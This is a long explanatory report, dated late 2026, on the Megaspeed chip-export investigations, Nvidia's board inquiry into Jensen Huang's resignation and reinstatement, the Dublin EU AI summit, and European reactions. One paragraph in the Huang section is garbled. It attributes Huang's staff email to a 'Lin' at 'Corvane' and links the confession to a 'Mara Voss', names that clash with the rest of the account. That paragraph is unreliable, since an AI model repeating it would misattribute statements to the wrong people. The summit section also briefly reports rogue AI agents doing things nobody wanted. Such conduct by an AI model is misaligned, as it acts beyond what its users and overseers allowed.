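It is also unclear when and why Nvidia dropped Megaspeed. A spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the ban on sales dates from June 2025, and the joint statement gives the same month. But in November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and had been told no. Teter reportedly told the White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with the company because of the bad publicity around Alice Huang, which began, at least in the American press, in October 2025.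 Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia Cloud Partner on 10 November 2026. These statements may be compatible, since a company can stop selling as a precaution without being ordered to, but Nvidia has not publicly reconciled them.

### Where the investigations stand

The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, before the newspaper stories appeared, after it detected suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and the inspection followed in June.

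The handover to the Justice Department is in dispute. On 9 November 2026 the Times reported that the Commerce inquiry had stopped after Teter approached its investigators, saying that senior officials in the department had agreed to the contact. According to 黃, Commerce officials said those superiors had neither told investigators to share information with Nvidia nor interfered in the case. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports about Megaspeed, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). The joint statement, which the departments issued in mid-November partly to correct "inaccurate information", describes an orderly transfer and does not mention Teter.

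On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata and five other companies on the Entity List, a register of foreign businesses that American companies may not supply without a licence. Officials will presume that licence applications should be denied. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say in the rule that any had taken place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The government can list a company without advance notice and on much less evidence than a conviction requires. Bot Mutiny found no report of criminal charges against Megaspeed.

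One of the listed companies is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal means to defend itself.

Singapore police confirmed in October 2025 that they were investigating Megaspeed for suspected breaches of domestic law, and later accounts describe the suspected offences as corporate fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers. The Home Affairs Ministry has said that it did not investigate Alice Huang over alleged ties to China, so her detention in 2025 does not corroborate the spying allegation. The Singapore case could still be relevant to whether chips reached China. If someone lied to a server maker about where the hardware would end up, that might be fraud in Singapore and part of a diversion scheme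 in the United States.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November that the inquiry and talks with Washington were continuing. "We do not want Singapore to be used and abused as a ..." he said. Malaysia's trade ministry said the same day that the country's investment authority would advise every data-centre operator not to host or serve the listed companies (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*). Megaspeed's largest landlord had already dropped it. If the company now has to move its servers, they will be harder to trace.

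### Records that would settle the question

Serial numbers would be the best evidence. Investigators could use them to look in data centres and warehouses for every processor that Nvidia and its partners sold to Megaspeed, including the 50,000 missing from Nvidia's count. They would have to check all the sites at about the same time, so that nobody could show them the same servers twice. A sales record, scrap certificate or export document would have to account for any chip they could not find.

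Electricity bills would provide a cruder check. An H100, a common Nvidia chip of the previous generation, uses up to about 700 watts, so 136,000 of them running at full power would need about 95 megawatts, not counting cooling. If the data centres Megaspeed rented used only a fraction of that, many of its chips were idle or somewhere else. Requests for replacement parts might also show which machines were failing and where.

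Customs records from Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand could show shipments leaving for China or Hong Kong, although a smuggler is unlikely to have declared them accurately. Purchasing documents inside China are another possible source. Yang (2026) used such documents in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* to show that restricted institutions had obtained Nvidia hardware. Investigators would again need serial numbers or a chain of invoices to connect chips like these to Megaspeed.

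Only an inventory can show where the chips are. Customer contracts and login records would show how much of its computing power Megaspeed rented to Chinese companies, and bank and shareholder records would show who controls Swiftdata. The Commerce Department wrote to Nvidia about its concerns, and a Republican senator has also demanded those letters, which could show what Nvidia knew and when.

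## Nvidia's inquiry and Huang's resignation and return

Between 8 and 23 November 2026, Nvidia's board declared its confidence in Jensen Huang, accepted his resignation, ruled out his return and then reinstated him. During this time, its own lawyers were supposed to be investigating whether Chinese intelligence had targeted him. The board announced no findings from that inquiry when he left or when he came back.

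### How the inquiry began

Nvidia had by then defended Huang's account for more than a year. When The New York Times first asked the company about Alice Huang in September 2025, Nvidia insisted that she and Jensen Huang had only a business relationship. He kept to that story for 13 months, according to Business Standard's *The secret Jensen Huang kept for more than a year* (2026), a republished Times reconstruction based on conversations with more than 100 people. Colleagues questioned him internally from late 2025, and he denied having been unfaithful, according to Bloomberg's *Whatever. I don’t care* (2026). The board looked into the matter about a year after those questions began.

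The directors were slow to act. Bloomberg reports that most were long-time investors, business partners and friends of Huang, and that after the October stories they were reluctant even to comment. On 6 November, the Financial Times reported that US officials believed the relationship was romantic. Teter, the general counsel and board secretary, confronted Huang at his house, and Huang confessed. Most directors still wanted to say nothing in public, but Teter told them they had to act.

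On 8 November the board announced an independent investigation "in light of recent reporting" that Huang had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort. A committee of independent directors would oversee it, with outside lawyers. Two days later Nvidia named the lawyers as Joon H. Kim, a former acting chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, and his firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz.

In the statement Nvidia published, the board also said that it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised national security or Nvidia's secrets, and that it "has confidence in Jensen and his leadership team". The board had not yet announced who would investigate, so the statement reflected what the directors knew that Sunday and was not a finding. The wording also presented Huang as somebody else's target, which made it easier to keep him in post while the lawyers worked.

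Lin emailed the staff the same day. In the email, published as Corvane's *A Message to Our Company*, he wrote that he had been unfaithful to his wife, that there was "no excuse" for it and that he had fallen short of his responsibility to the company. He promised to cooperate with the investigation and earn back his colleagues' confidence. He did not name the woman or say whether he had told her anything about Corvane's business. Two newspaper accounts of his confession to the general counsel connect it with Mara Voss, but both rely on unnamed people.

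Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, is in an awkward position because he pushed the board into acting but had also dealt with US officials over Megaspeed. Those contacts are now in dispute. The board promised to examine "all available information", which could include Teter's conduct but does not commit the lawyers to examining it.

### What changed in four days

On 11 November the New York Times reported that Huang had also had a relationship with an Nvidia executive who reported directly to him. The board moved much faster this time, meeting remotely that day and talking late into the night. According to Bloomberg, the directors left Huang no choice but to resign. TechSpot's *Nvidia board reportedly preparing to oust Jensen Huang after second affair report* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal story, published before he resigned, that the board was preparing to remove him.

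Huang resigned as president, chief executive and director on the morning of 12 November, a day before the Dublin AI summit. Colette Kress, finance chief since 2013, became interim chief executive and kept her existing job. Harvey Jones, a long-standing director who once ran the chip-design software company Synopsys, became the board's first chair. Nvidia praised Huang's contributions as "profound" and gave no reason for his departure.

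Five days later, Jones told investors that Huang had resigned voluntarily after it came out that his personal behaviour did not meet the company's code of conduct or its "cultural norms", as quoted in The Hitavada's *Hours after Huang offers to return, Nvidia chair says no plan* (2026). "Voluntarily" is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's version, except in the formal sense that Huang resigned before the directors could vote him out. Jones did not specify the behaviour and refused to take questions about the departure, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chair says the board will not rehire Huang as CEO* (2026).

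The timing suggests that the second report was decisive. The board had known of Huang's affair with the alleged Chinese agent for several days and still backed him. But the directors could judge a relationship with a subordinate under the company's own rules, without access to secret intelligence. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, said this made it "much tougher for the board to leave him in position". Trust was also an issue, because Huang had just apologised to the whole company, and within three days a newspaper reported something he had left out.

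Nvidia therefore never said that Huang left because of espionage, and his resignation is not evidence that the US intelligence assessment was right.

### Eleven days without Huang

On 17 November Huang said he would be "honored" to return if the board allowed it, as Bond and Ruwitch report in *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026). Hours later Jones opened the company's earnings call by ruling out his return. He said the board had unanimously accepted the resignation and hired the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles to find a permanent successor. Nvidia had already approached Rene Haas, who runs the British chip designer Arm, according to a headline carried by Business Standard.

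The board also set up a permanent committee on national security and export controls that day. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs it, and the other members are Stephen Neal and John Dabiri. Nvidia said that the committee would meet at least four times a year and hire outside experts. It also said that security and trade compliance staff would report directly to the committee, and to Kress on daily business.

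None of this satisfied the people who wanted Huang back. A petition was growing, and his supporters included Elon Musk and President Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chairman says board does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026). The Information's *How Trump Put Jensen Huang Back in Charge of Nvidia* also lists shareholders and thousands of employees among his supporters. Paul Graham, who founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote that everyone in tech except the board thought the board had made "a huge mistake".

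They had practical reasons as well as loyalty. About 60 executives had reported directly to Huang, far more than at most companies, so no single deputy could replace him. Nvidia also invests in and supports many other AI businesses, and some investors feared that this support would weaken or collapse without him, as Nolan reports in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026).

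### Who brought him back

On Sunday 22 November, Trump posted that he hoped Nvidia would take Huang back, which he called "the best thing for the Company" and for the country, as Orton reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (2026). Semafor, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that Trump also dialled into a board meeting that weekend to argue for Huang's return. The directors voted to reinstate Huang on Sunday evening, again unanimously, according to Tangermann's *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting and Chastised Them* (2026). Nvidia announced the reinstatement, effective immediately, on the morning of 23 November.

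Formally, the board decided to reinstate Huang, but Nvidia acknowledged that the directors had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and that, "based on that input", they were confident his return posed no national security risk. The White House told Newsweek that Trump had been "totally involved". "They did ask for assurance on the national security threat," Trump told CNBC, adding that his administration had given it "at least with everything we know". Administration officials had spent the weekend working out how to bring Huang back, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026).

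It is hard to tell how much the president's call mattered, because the share price also put pressure on the directors to reinstate Huang. Dan Ives, a financial analyst and prominent enthusiast for technology shares, thought the board "had no choice but to bring him back". The government's assurance may also have given the directors a defence if the decision turned out badly. Without it, they would have been relying on their own judgement to reinstate a man whose links to a suspected spy were still under investigation.

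It is unclear how much the assurance was worth. Nvidia did not identify the officials who gave it or the information behind it, as Mollman points out in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (2026). Other officials in the same government had reportedly warned cabinet members about the relationship in the spring. The warning and the assurance can be reconciled, because a secret affair loses much of its leverage once everyone knows about it. Huang may well have been a smaller risk in late November than he was in October, but this does not help establish whether he told Alice Huang anything of value while the affair was still secret.

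### On what terms

Huang got back all three of his posts. Jones stayed on as chair and Kress returned to being only finance chief. The board attached several measures to the announcement:

- The inquiry would "proceed to conclusion", with Huang's cooperation.
- Nvidia would hire its first chief compliance officer, who would report to a committee of the board.
- The new committee on national security and export controls would hire lawyers with experience of national security, who would in turn bring in expert advisers.

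These measures apply to the company. The board announced no restrictions on Huang himself, such as limits on whom he may meet alone or a duty to report contacts with foreign customers, and Nolan lists the controls on him among the open questions. Under the arrangement of 17 November, the security and trade compliance staff answered to the chief executive on daily business, and if that arrangement still holds, they now answer to Huang on those matters.

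When Nvidia announced Huang's return, its inquiry had been open for 15 days and the lead lawyer had been publicly in place for 13. The board did not cite any conclusion by the lawyer. It said it was satisfied about Huang's "candor" after a series of discussions and meetings with him, and it relied on the government for the security question. Those conversations are a weak basis for judging his honesty, given that he had denied the affair to colleagues for about a year. He may have been entirely frank in November, but the directors decided that he was before their investigators had reported.

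The subject of the inquiry is a little uncertain. Nvidia has consistently described it as an investigation into a foreign intelligence effort aimed at Huang, but when Trump welcomed Huang's reinstatement, he urged the company to continue its "thorough internal investigation of the Company's compliance with U.S. export controls". An inquiry into export controls would have to account for the missing Megaspeed chips, which an inquiry into the affair could largely ignore.

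### Who objected

Critics asked why the board had changed its mind while several investigations were still running, and whether it had given in to political pressure. Basu, in *Nvidia's one-man board* (2026), counts Trump's role among the most extraordinary presidential interventions in corporate history. Michael McCaul, a Republican and former chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said on 29 November that Trump's push to reinstate Huang was itself a national security risk, according to Stanciuc in *Jensen Huang faces Congress behind closed doors and under oath* (2026).

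Some of Nvidia's customers were uneasy before Huang resigned. Companies that resell and install Nvidia's systems told the trade publication CRN that a few buyers were worried about security. At least one had paused a purchase because it feared the deal would cause it problems if the inquiry ended badly (Martin, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*, 2026). One delayed order is trivial for a company of Nvidia's size, but Huang's reinstatement did not resolve the concern that caused the delay.

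### The market reaction

Nvidia's shares were down 6.6 per cent at 6 a.m. in New York on 12 November, before the market opened, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia board considers removing CEO Jensen Huang, Financial Times reports* (2026). Investors knew by then of the second relationship and the late board meeting, but not yet of the resignation. Rasgon said, "Jensen is Nvidia, right?", and Bernstein halved its target price for the shares from $400 to $200.

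The heavier selling came the following week, even though Nvidia had just reported better results than analysts expected. Tangermann writes that by Friday 20 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had lost all its gains for the year. Huang's absence was probably not the only cause. The US government had tightened its chip rules that Monday, and the next day Nvidia had disclosed that it was no longer shipping licensed chips to China.

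The rebound is clearer evidence of how much investors valued Huang, because it directly followed the announcement. Nvidia rose 29 per cent before the market opened on 23 November and was up about 34 per cent at midday, enough to reverse an earlier fall of about 25 per cent. Nolan also reports rises of 5 per cent in the S&P 500, 6.8 per cent in the Dow Jones and 3.2 per cent in the Nasdaq. Nvidia makes up roughly 6 or 7 per cent of the S&P 500, so its own shares can explain only about two percentage points of that index's rise. The rest came from other companies, which suggests that investors had come to think Huang's position mattered to the whole market.

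### The shareholder lawsuits

A shareholder sued Nvidia and Huang on 9 November, the day after the email to staff. The suit accuses them of misleading investors about national security concerns and the risk to Nvidia's reputation, according to Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Over CEO's Fling With Suspected Spy*. They allegedly did so when responding to press reports about the affair, according to The New Indian Express' *Nvidia and Jensen Huang face shareholder lawsuit alleging investors were misled* (2026). The suit also covers Nvidia's statements about its dealings with Megaspeed, Levine writes in *Nvidia Securities Class Action (NVDA)* (2026).

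The case is a proposed class action, in which one investor sues on behalf of everyone in the same position. A judge must first approve the class, and none had done so by 17 November. The class would include people who bought Nvidia securities between 19 December 2024 and 12 November 2026. Investors have until 8 January 2027 to apply to lead the case, according to Hagens Berman's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA) Securities Class Action* (2026), a page on which the law firm invites them to contact it.

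To win a case like this, investors generally have to show that a company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Huang's interview of 29 October, in which he called his dealings with Alice Huang "completely normal", looks like their best evidence. But it can only have misled people who bought in the last two weeks of the period. The plaintiffs need earlier statements to cover earlier buyers, because silence alone is generally not fraud under these rules. The rebound in the shares may also reduce the damages they can claim, because US law caps damages by reference to the average share price over the 90 days after the truth emerges.

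Nvidia did not mention the litigation in its statements on Huang's resignation and reinstatement. Defendants in such cases usually respond in court only after a judge has chosen an investor to lead the case, so a full answer would come in 2027.

A second suit, in a federal court in California, accuses Nvidia's directors and senior executives of making $2 billion from insider trades while ignoring warning signs about the affair, according to Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair*. No court has ruled on either suit. The second suit complicates the inquiry because it concerns what the directors knew and when, and a committee of the board oversees the investigators. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, has separately opened a civil investigation into whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report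 cited by Nolan.

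## The Dublin AI summit and how far the affair overshadowed it

The EU leaders met at the Convention Centre in Dublin the day after Huang resigned. Some news reports described the turmoil at Nvidia as the backdrop to the meeting, but more of the coverage described the war in Ukraine as the competing subject, in particular a dispute over who should speak for Europe in the peace talks.

### Why Costa called the meeting

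On 3 November, António Costa invited the EU's national leaders to the Dublin summit as president of the European Council, the body in which they meet (Costa, *Informal meeting of Heads of State or Government of 13 November 2026*, 2026). He wrote that AI was developing so fast that "a first dedicated discussion, at leaders' level, is now needed" (Reuters, in Dunya News, *EU leaders seek to tackle challenges at first ever AI summit*, 2026). On X, he said the leaders would discuss how the EU could strengthen its "competitiveness and AI sovereignty" and contribute to international cooperation on governing AI (The Brussels Times, *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week*, 2026).

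The affair did not prompt the summit. Costa sent the letter after the first allegations appeared, but nine days before Huang resigned. The Irish government had planned the meeting long in advance, according to Tech Policy Press' *Europe’s AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit* (2026).

European leaders already had other reasons to worry about technological sovereignty, the EU's aim of depending less on foreign suppliers for critical technology. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026) reports that in June the US government cut off all foreign countries from the most powerful models of the American developer Anthropic for two weeks. Tech Policy Press reports that Elon Musk's SpaceX throttled Ukraine's drones in October. President Volodymyr Zelensky said this left civilians more exposed to Russian attack. Europe does not expect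 to have its own alternative to SpaceX's Starlink satellite network until 2029.

Safety was the other worry. Reuters described alarm over a series of incidents in which rogue AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had done things nobody wanted. Large American technology companies had signed a voluntary, non-binding code of conduct in September, but many scientists were still calling for internationally coordinated rules.

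### The agenda and the two guests

The leaders were to discuss first how Europe could become a "leading and sovereign player" in AI, and then the technology's risks and international cooperation on governing it. A steering note listed computing, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models among the things Europe buys from foreign providers. Mercer (2026), in *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin*, adds that the note tied stronger European capacity to public and private investment, new infrastructure and affordable clean energy.

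Each part had a guest suited to its topic. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, joined the discussion on how AI could help the European economy and how Europe could develop more of its own AI. Mistral is widely considered Europe's best developer of AI models, although its technology lags behind that of American and Chinese competitors. When American chief executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, called this year for AI development to slow down, Mistral urged Europe to press ahead, according to the AFP story *EU leaders to hold first ever talks on AI in Dublin* (2026), published by eNCA. Mensch had a commercial interest in the subject because Mistral would benefit from public money for computing and from European customers who preferred European models.

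Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped found modern AI, joined the discussion of its dangers. He left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to speak more freely about them. The leaders discussed fundamental rights, children's rights, democracy, jobs, cybersecurity and market concentration. Mercer lists these subjects but quotes neither guest, and does not say that anyone mentioned Nvidia, which would have been relevant to market concentration.

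Before the meeting, Estonia and Finland wrote to the other countries about both halves of the agenda, asking for EU-level arrangements to respond to serious AI incidents and for investment in advanced AI. Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, compared reliance on foreign technology with Europe's past reliance on imported fossil fuels and critical minerals. "We should not make the same mistake," he told AFP.

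Ireland, the host, leaned towards competitiveness. It held the six-month rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, and had put simpler regulation at the centre of its programme. That includes the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends the EU's AI Act and data protection law. Critics say the package favours business and weakens human rights protections. At a separate AI summit that Ireland held in October, most speakers came from industry and none from civil society organisations.

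### What came out of it

The leaders took no binding decision on AI. They and the heads of the EU institutions left Dublin with a set of plans, estimates and dates, most of which appear in Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026):

- Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, said Europe was planning seven AI gigafactories. She expected them to mobilise about €30 billion.
- She estimated that technological sovereignty more broadly would take at least €500 billion of investment, and promised a financing proposal at the next meeting.
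- Costa said that the leaders would return to AI governance in February 2027. Mercer gives the date and place as 5 February at Alden Biesen, in Belgium.
- Costa also said that AI's effects on society would be a central theme of the EU's Social Summit in 2027.
- President Emmanuel Macron of France said that he and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, would host European technology leaders in Paris on 2 December.

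The €500 billion figure is about 17 times the sum for the gigafactories, but it was an estimate of need with no funding attached. Costa said the EU's next long-term budget, especially a proposed European Competitiveness Fund, would be decisive, but the member states were still fighting over it.

On 30 November, after the summit, the Commission received a "blueprint" for closing the AI gap with the United States and China, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026). The headline overstates this progress, because receiving a blueprint is not the same as adopting or funding it.

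Global Times' commentary *The AI summit that got derailed* (2026), published two days after the meeting, criticised the leaders for failing to pass even a concluding document. This is a weak criticism, because informal meetings exist for "open political discussion and strategic reflection", according to the Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU's *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government*. The lack of money is a better reason to doubt how much the summit achieved.

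### The gigafactories and their dependence on Nvidia

An AI gigafactory is a very large data centre for training AI models. On 30 July, the Commission opened the competition to build up to seven of them, as EUbusiness reported in *EU launches €30 bn AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). The €30 billion plan that von der Leyen mentioned in Dublin was therefore more than three months old. Only €10 billion of it is public funding. *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission hopes this will attract the other €20 billion from private investors.

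Each site is supposed to hold at least 100,000 cutting-edge AI chips, which would make it roughly four times as powerful as the AI data centres now running in the EU. There are 19 of those, so seven gigafactories would raise total capacity to about two and a half times its present level. But the plan had barely started by November. The budget dispute was holding it up, and Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* that delays and funding problems had been piling up for months.

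The gigafactories will probably depend heavily on Nvidia, even though the plan does not appear to require its chips. Seven sites with 100,000 chips each need 700,000 chips. These would cost $31.5 billion, or nearly €29 billion, at about $45,000 each, the price implied by Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia's GB300. At the $34,000 average for Megaspeed's earlier purchases, they would cost nearly €22 billion. Both prices are rough, because they may include other server parts and a large buyer might get a discount. Still, chips could easily take most of the €30 billion before anyone paid for buildings or electricity, and much of that money would go to Nvidia. Bidders could choose AMD for some of the work, but it is also American and subject to the same US export controls. Europe has no comparable supplier. The EU's Chips Act was meant to double Europe's share of the world chip market to 20 per cent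 by 2030, but Reuters reported that it would probably miss that target.

Europe's sovereignty plan therefore begins with a very large order of foreign chips. Owning the data centres would still give Europeans some protection. If Washington cut off access to an American model again, a European company could keep running its own model on chips already installed in Europe, but it would need American approval or goodwill to replace those chips or add more. None of this depends on who runs Nvidia, which may be one reason the gigafactory plan looked the same after Huang resigned.

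### The dispute over Ukraine

The AI summit was the second of two large meetings in Dublin that week. On Thursday 12 November, about 50 leaders met in the same building for the European Political Community, a forum that European countries set up after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. President Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner flew in that day to see Zelensky, straight from talks with Vladimir Putin in Moscow. The EU leaders then added Ukraine to Friday's agenda as a second major topic.

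Their immediate problem was that the Americans were talking to both sides and Europe had not agreed on who would represent it. Euronews' *Ukraine envoy row hijacks EU leaders’ first AI summit* (2026), published at seven on Friday morning, Brussels time, forecast that this question was "set to dominate" the day. The Portuguese and Greek versions used verbs meaning "overshadow". Euronews published the story before the leaders sat down, so it is better evidence of what reporters in Dublin expected than of how the leaders spent their time.

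The outcome suggests the forecast was at least partly right. Costa announced on Friday afternoon that the EU institutions would form a negotiating team with Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland. Britain is not in the EU but belongs to the Coalition of the Willing, a group of countries supporting Ukraine. EconoTimes, Mercer's outlet, noted that the European Council, in its own account, called this line-up a proposal. Even so, it was more definite than anything the leaders decided about AI.

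Ukraine was also more urgent. Peace talks were under way, and the leaders were due to discuss Ukraine's finances on 26 and 27 November. They could put off a decision about data centres until February without much immediate harm. Global Times makes the same argument at length and concludes that Ukraine became the summit's "main focus". As a Chinese state newspaper, it had an interest in portraying Europe as weak and distracted. It does not mention the Huang affair, which it also had an interest in leaving out.

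### How ten reports described the summit

Ten reports from 12 to 14 November give a rough test of whether the affair overshadowed the meeting. They include the previews and roundups already described, Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026) on the opening, a Greek-language preview from the Cyprus News Agency, and Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry* (2026), published on Friday afternoon. For the Euronews and Cyprus News Agency reports, the comparison covers only the headline and the summary or opening, where a reporter would normally mention the main distraction.

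| Report | Published | Where Huang or Nvidia appears | Distraction or backdrop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Policy Press | 12 Nov | Not in its account of the agenda and security threats | Cyberattacks and bomb threats |
| Cyprus News Agency | 13 Nov, before the meeting | Not in the headline or opening | None |
| Euronews, first story | 13 Nov, before the meeting | Not in the headline or summary | Row over the Ukraine envoy |
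| Stanciuc, The Next Web | 13 Nov, before the meeting | One clause in the seventh paragraph | Rogue AI agents, Nvidia's loss of its chief, Ukraine |
| AFP, on eNCA | 13 Nov, before the meeting | Fourth to seventh paragraphs | The Nvidia scandal |
| Reuters, on Dunya News | 13 Nov, preview | Second paragraph | Rogue AI agents, Huang's resignation, Ukraine |
| Xinhua, opening report | 13 Nov | Nowhere | Ukraine, as a second topic |
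| Euronews, second story | 13 Nov, afternoon | Not in the headline or summary | None |
| Xinhua, roundup | After the meeting | Nowhere | Ukraine, as a second topic |
| Mercer, EconoTimes | 14 Nov | Nowhere | None |

Three of the ten stories mention Huang or Nvidia's loss of its chief, none of them in the headline. Five present Ukraine as a competing subject. Only the AFP story mentions the espionage allegation, which China denies. Reuters reported that Huang's resignation had left the industry "without its biggest champion" but did not say why he had resigned. Stanciuc wrote only that Nvidia had lost its chief executive, without naming him. Stanciuc's wording is so close to Reuters' that it may well derive from it, in which case only two newsrooms in the sample independently chose to mention the matter.

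All three mentions also come from previews. Reporters writing on Friday morning had fresh news of a resignation and a fall in technology shares, but no results from the summit. The two fullest accounts written afterwards, by Xinhua and Mercer, do not mention Nvidia. This pattern would be expected if the affair was background news with little effect on the meeting.

Xinhua's two reports deserve somewhat less weight, because it is a Chinese state news agency and had an obvious reason not to mention an allegation of Chinese spying. Of the other eight reports, three mention Huang or Nvidia's loss of its chief, and three present Ukraine as a competing subject. Only the first Euronews story describes something as taking over the summit, and it blamed the Ukraine dispute.

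AFP's story is the best evidence that the affair overshadowed the summit. It set the summit "against the backdrop of the scandal roiling Nvidia", spent four paragraphs on the scandal and did not mention Ukraine. AFP and Reuters also supply stories to newspapers and broadcasters around the world, so their versions probably reached far more people than a count of one story each suggests.

The sample is small and mostly in English, and it measures how reporters described the summit. It supports the claim that Huang's departure was part of the background in some previews, but not that the affair displaced AI from the agenda or dominated coverage of the meeting. The affair could still have overshadowed the summit by drawing readers who might otherwise have read about Dublin that Friday. Testing that would require a count of front pages or readers, and would have to account for the possibility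 that a summit on AI funding might have drawn few readers even in a quiet week.

### Whether any leader raised the affair

None of the ten reports quotes a leader on Huang, Alice Huang or the espionage allegation. The closest they come is quoting an unnamed EU official, who told AFP before the meeting that Nvidia was not officially on the agenda but that nothing would stop anyone from "bringing it up". The official added that the leaders would probably want to discuss what the scandal might mean for security.

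No account of the summit's results in the sample confirms that prediction. Afterwards, Costa reportedly spoke about Ukraine, investment, public trust in AI and dependence on foreign technology, and von der Leyen about gigafactories, money and the negotiating team. The leaders met behind closed doors, so one of them may have raised Nvidia there. They had reason to avoid the subject in public, because nobody had proved the allegation and Europe will probably need many of the company's chips.

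## How Europeans reacted

Most of the reactions found in searches came from German newspapers, which drew lessons about Huang's advice to Trump, seduction as a spying method and how companies should protect themselves. Some of these lessons hold only if Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence, which nobody has proved and China denies. The searches found no comment on the affair by Wolfgang Ischinger, a former German ambassador to Washington and former chair of the Munich Security Conference, although he may have made one.

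### Officials and security services

In the ten reports on the Dublin summit, the only EU comment on the affair came from the unnamed official who expected leaders to discuss what it meant for security. Governments and members of the European Parliament may have commented elsewhere. In October, shortly before the first New York Times story, Huang and German Chancellor Friedrich Merz discussed AI in Germany, according to Schilling's *Versöhnliche Worte und eine Warnung*.

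Bavaria's domestic intelligence service has warned that attempts to spy on companies have intensified in recent years. Neumair (2026) linked this warning to the Huang affair in *Nach dem Nvidia-Skandal*, a 17 November article in Munich's Abendzeitung about how BMW, the chipmaker Infineon and other Bavarian companies defend themselves. The introduction presents the Huang case as showing that foreign spies can target any company. The allegations are unproven, so they cannot show this, but the Bavarian warning does not depend on them because it concerns a trend over several years.

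### Editorials and analysis

Christian Gottschalk asked in the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Spionage-Vorwurf* on 9 November whether Huang had represented Chinese interests in his dealings with Trump. He opened by claiming that Huang had always taken a different line on China from the US government, and that the spying allegations made it necessary to reassess this. The same article appeared in Brandenburg's Märkische Oderzeitung, as MOZ's *Spionage-Vorwurf*, and in two other regional papers, so four newspapers carried one writer's view.

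Huang's views on China were also in the news that day because Bloomberg had just released footage of an October interview in which he said of the restrictions on chip sales, "I think we made a mistake." *Jensen Huang's defense of China under scrutiny after alleged spy affair* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that he described China as a competitor but not an enemy, and said that anyone who cared about AI safety had to open a dialogue with the Chinese. He also said that Americans should respect China's wish to become prosperous.

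Huang sometimes agreed with the US government, so it is an exaggeration to say that he "always" differed from it. Trump approved the H200 sales in December 2025, and Huang applauded the decision. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Nvidia Affair Calls for Diligence, Work With China Continues* (2026) that, even after Huang had admitted to an affair, the US ambassador to China, David Perdue, said the scandal showed the need for diligence but would not undermine American contacts with China. Huang and the administration were not far apart, at least on whether to keep talking to Beijing.

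There is still a good case for re-examining what Huang told officials. The affair does not affect the merits of his argument that sales keep Chinese programmers dependent on American chips, and officials can test that argument against what Chinese companies buy. They cannot so easily check what he told them about his private conversations with customers, or about whether Nvidia knew where its chips went. His word on such matters deserves less trust now, even if the spying allegation is false, because he called his dealings with Alice Huang "completely normal" ten days before admitting to an affair.

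None of this shows that he represented Chinese interests. The best evidence would be advice that helped Beijing and hurt Nvidia, but the chip sales he publicly argued for would have made Nvidia money. Beijing then held up most of the H200 imports, which would be odd if it had used an agent to obtain them. This is not conclusive, because an intelligence service might want chips for Chinese companies while other officials in Beijing tried to reduce those companies' reliance on them.

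In *Spionageverdacht bei Nvidia*, published in the Berlin newspaper taz, Kretschmer (2026) compared the affair with earlier cases of seduction by spies. He wrote that if the allegation was true, it would not be the first such "Liebesfalle", or love trap. He found China's denial predictable and noted that Chinese state media were calling the story a conspiracy inflated by the New York Times and the Financial Times.

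Earlier love traps make the allegation more plausible because they show that spies use the method, but they are not enough to work out how often a suspected love trap turns out to be real. That would also require counting the suspicions that proved unfounded, which are much less likely to become known.

The comparison also depends on the claim, relayed in the introduction to Kretschmer's article, that Chinese state security arranged the affair. But Mattis, the former CIA analyst, thought the ministry might have drawn Alice Huang in only after the relationship began. In that case, earlier love traps would be a poor guide to what happened.

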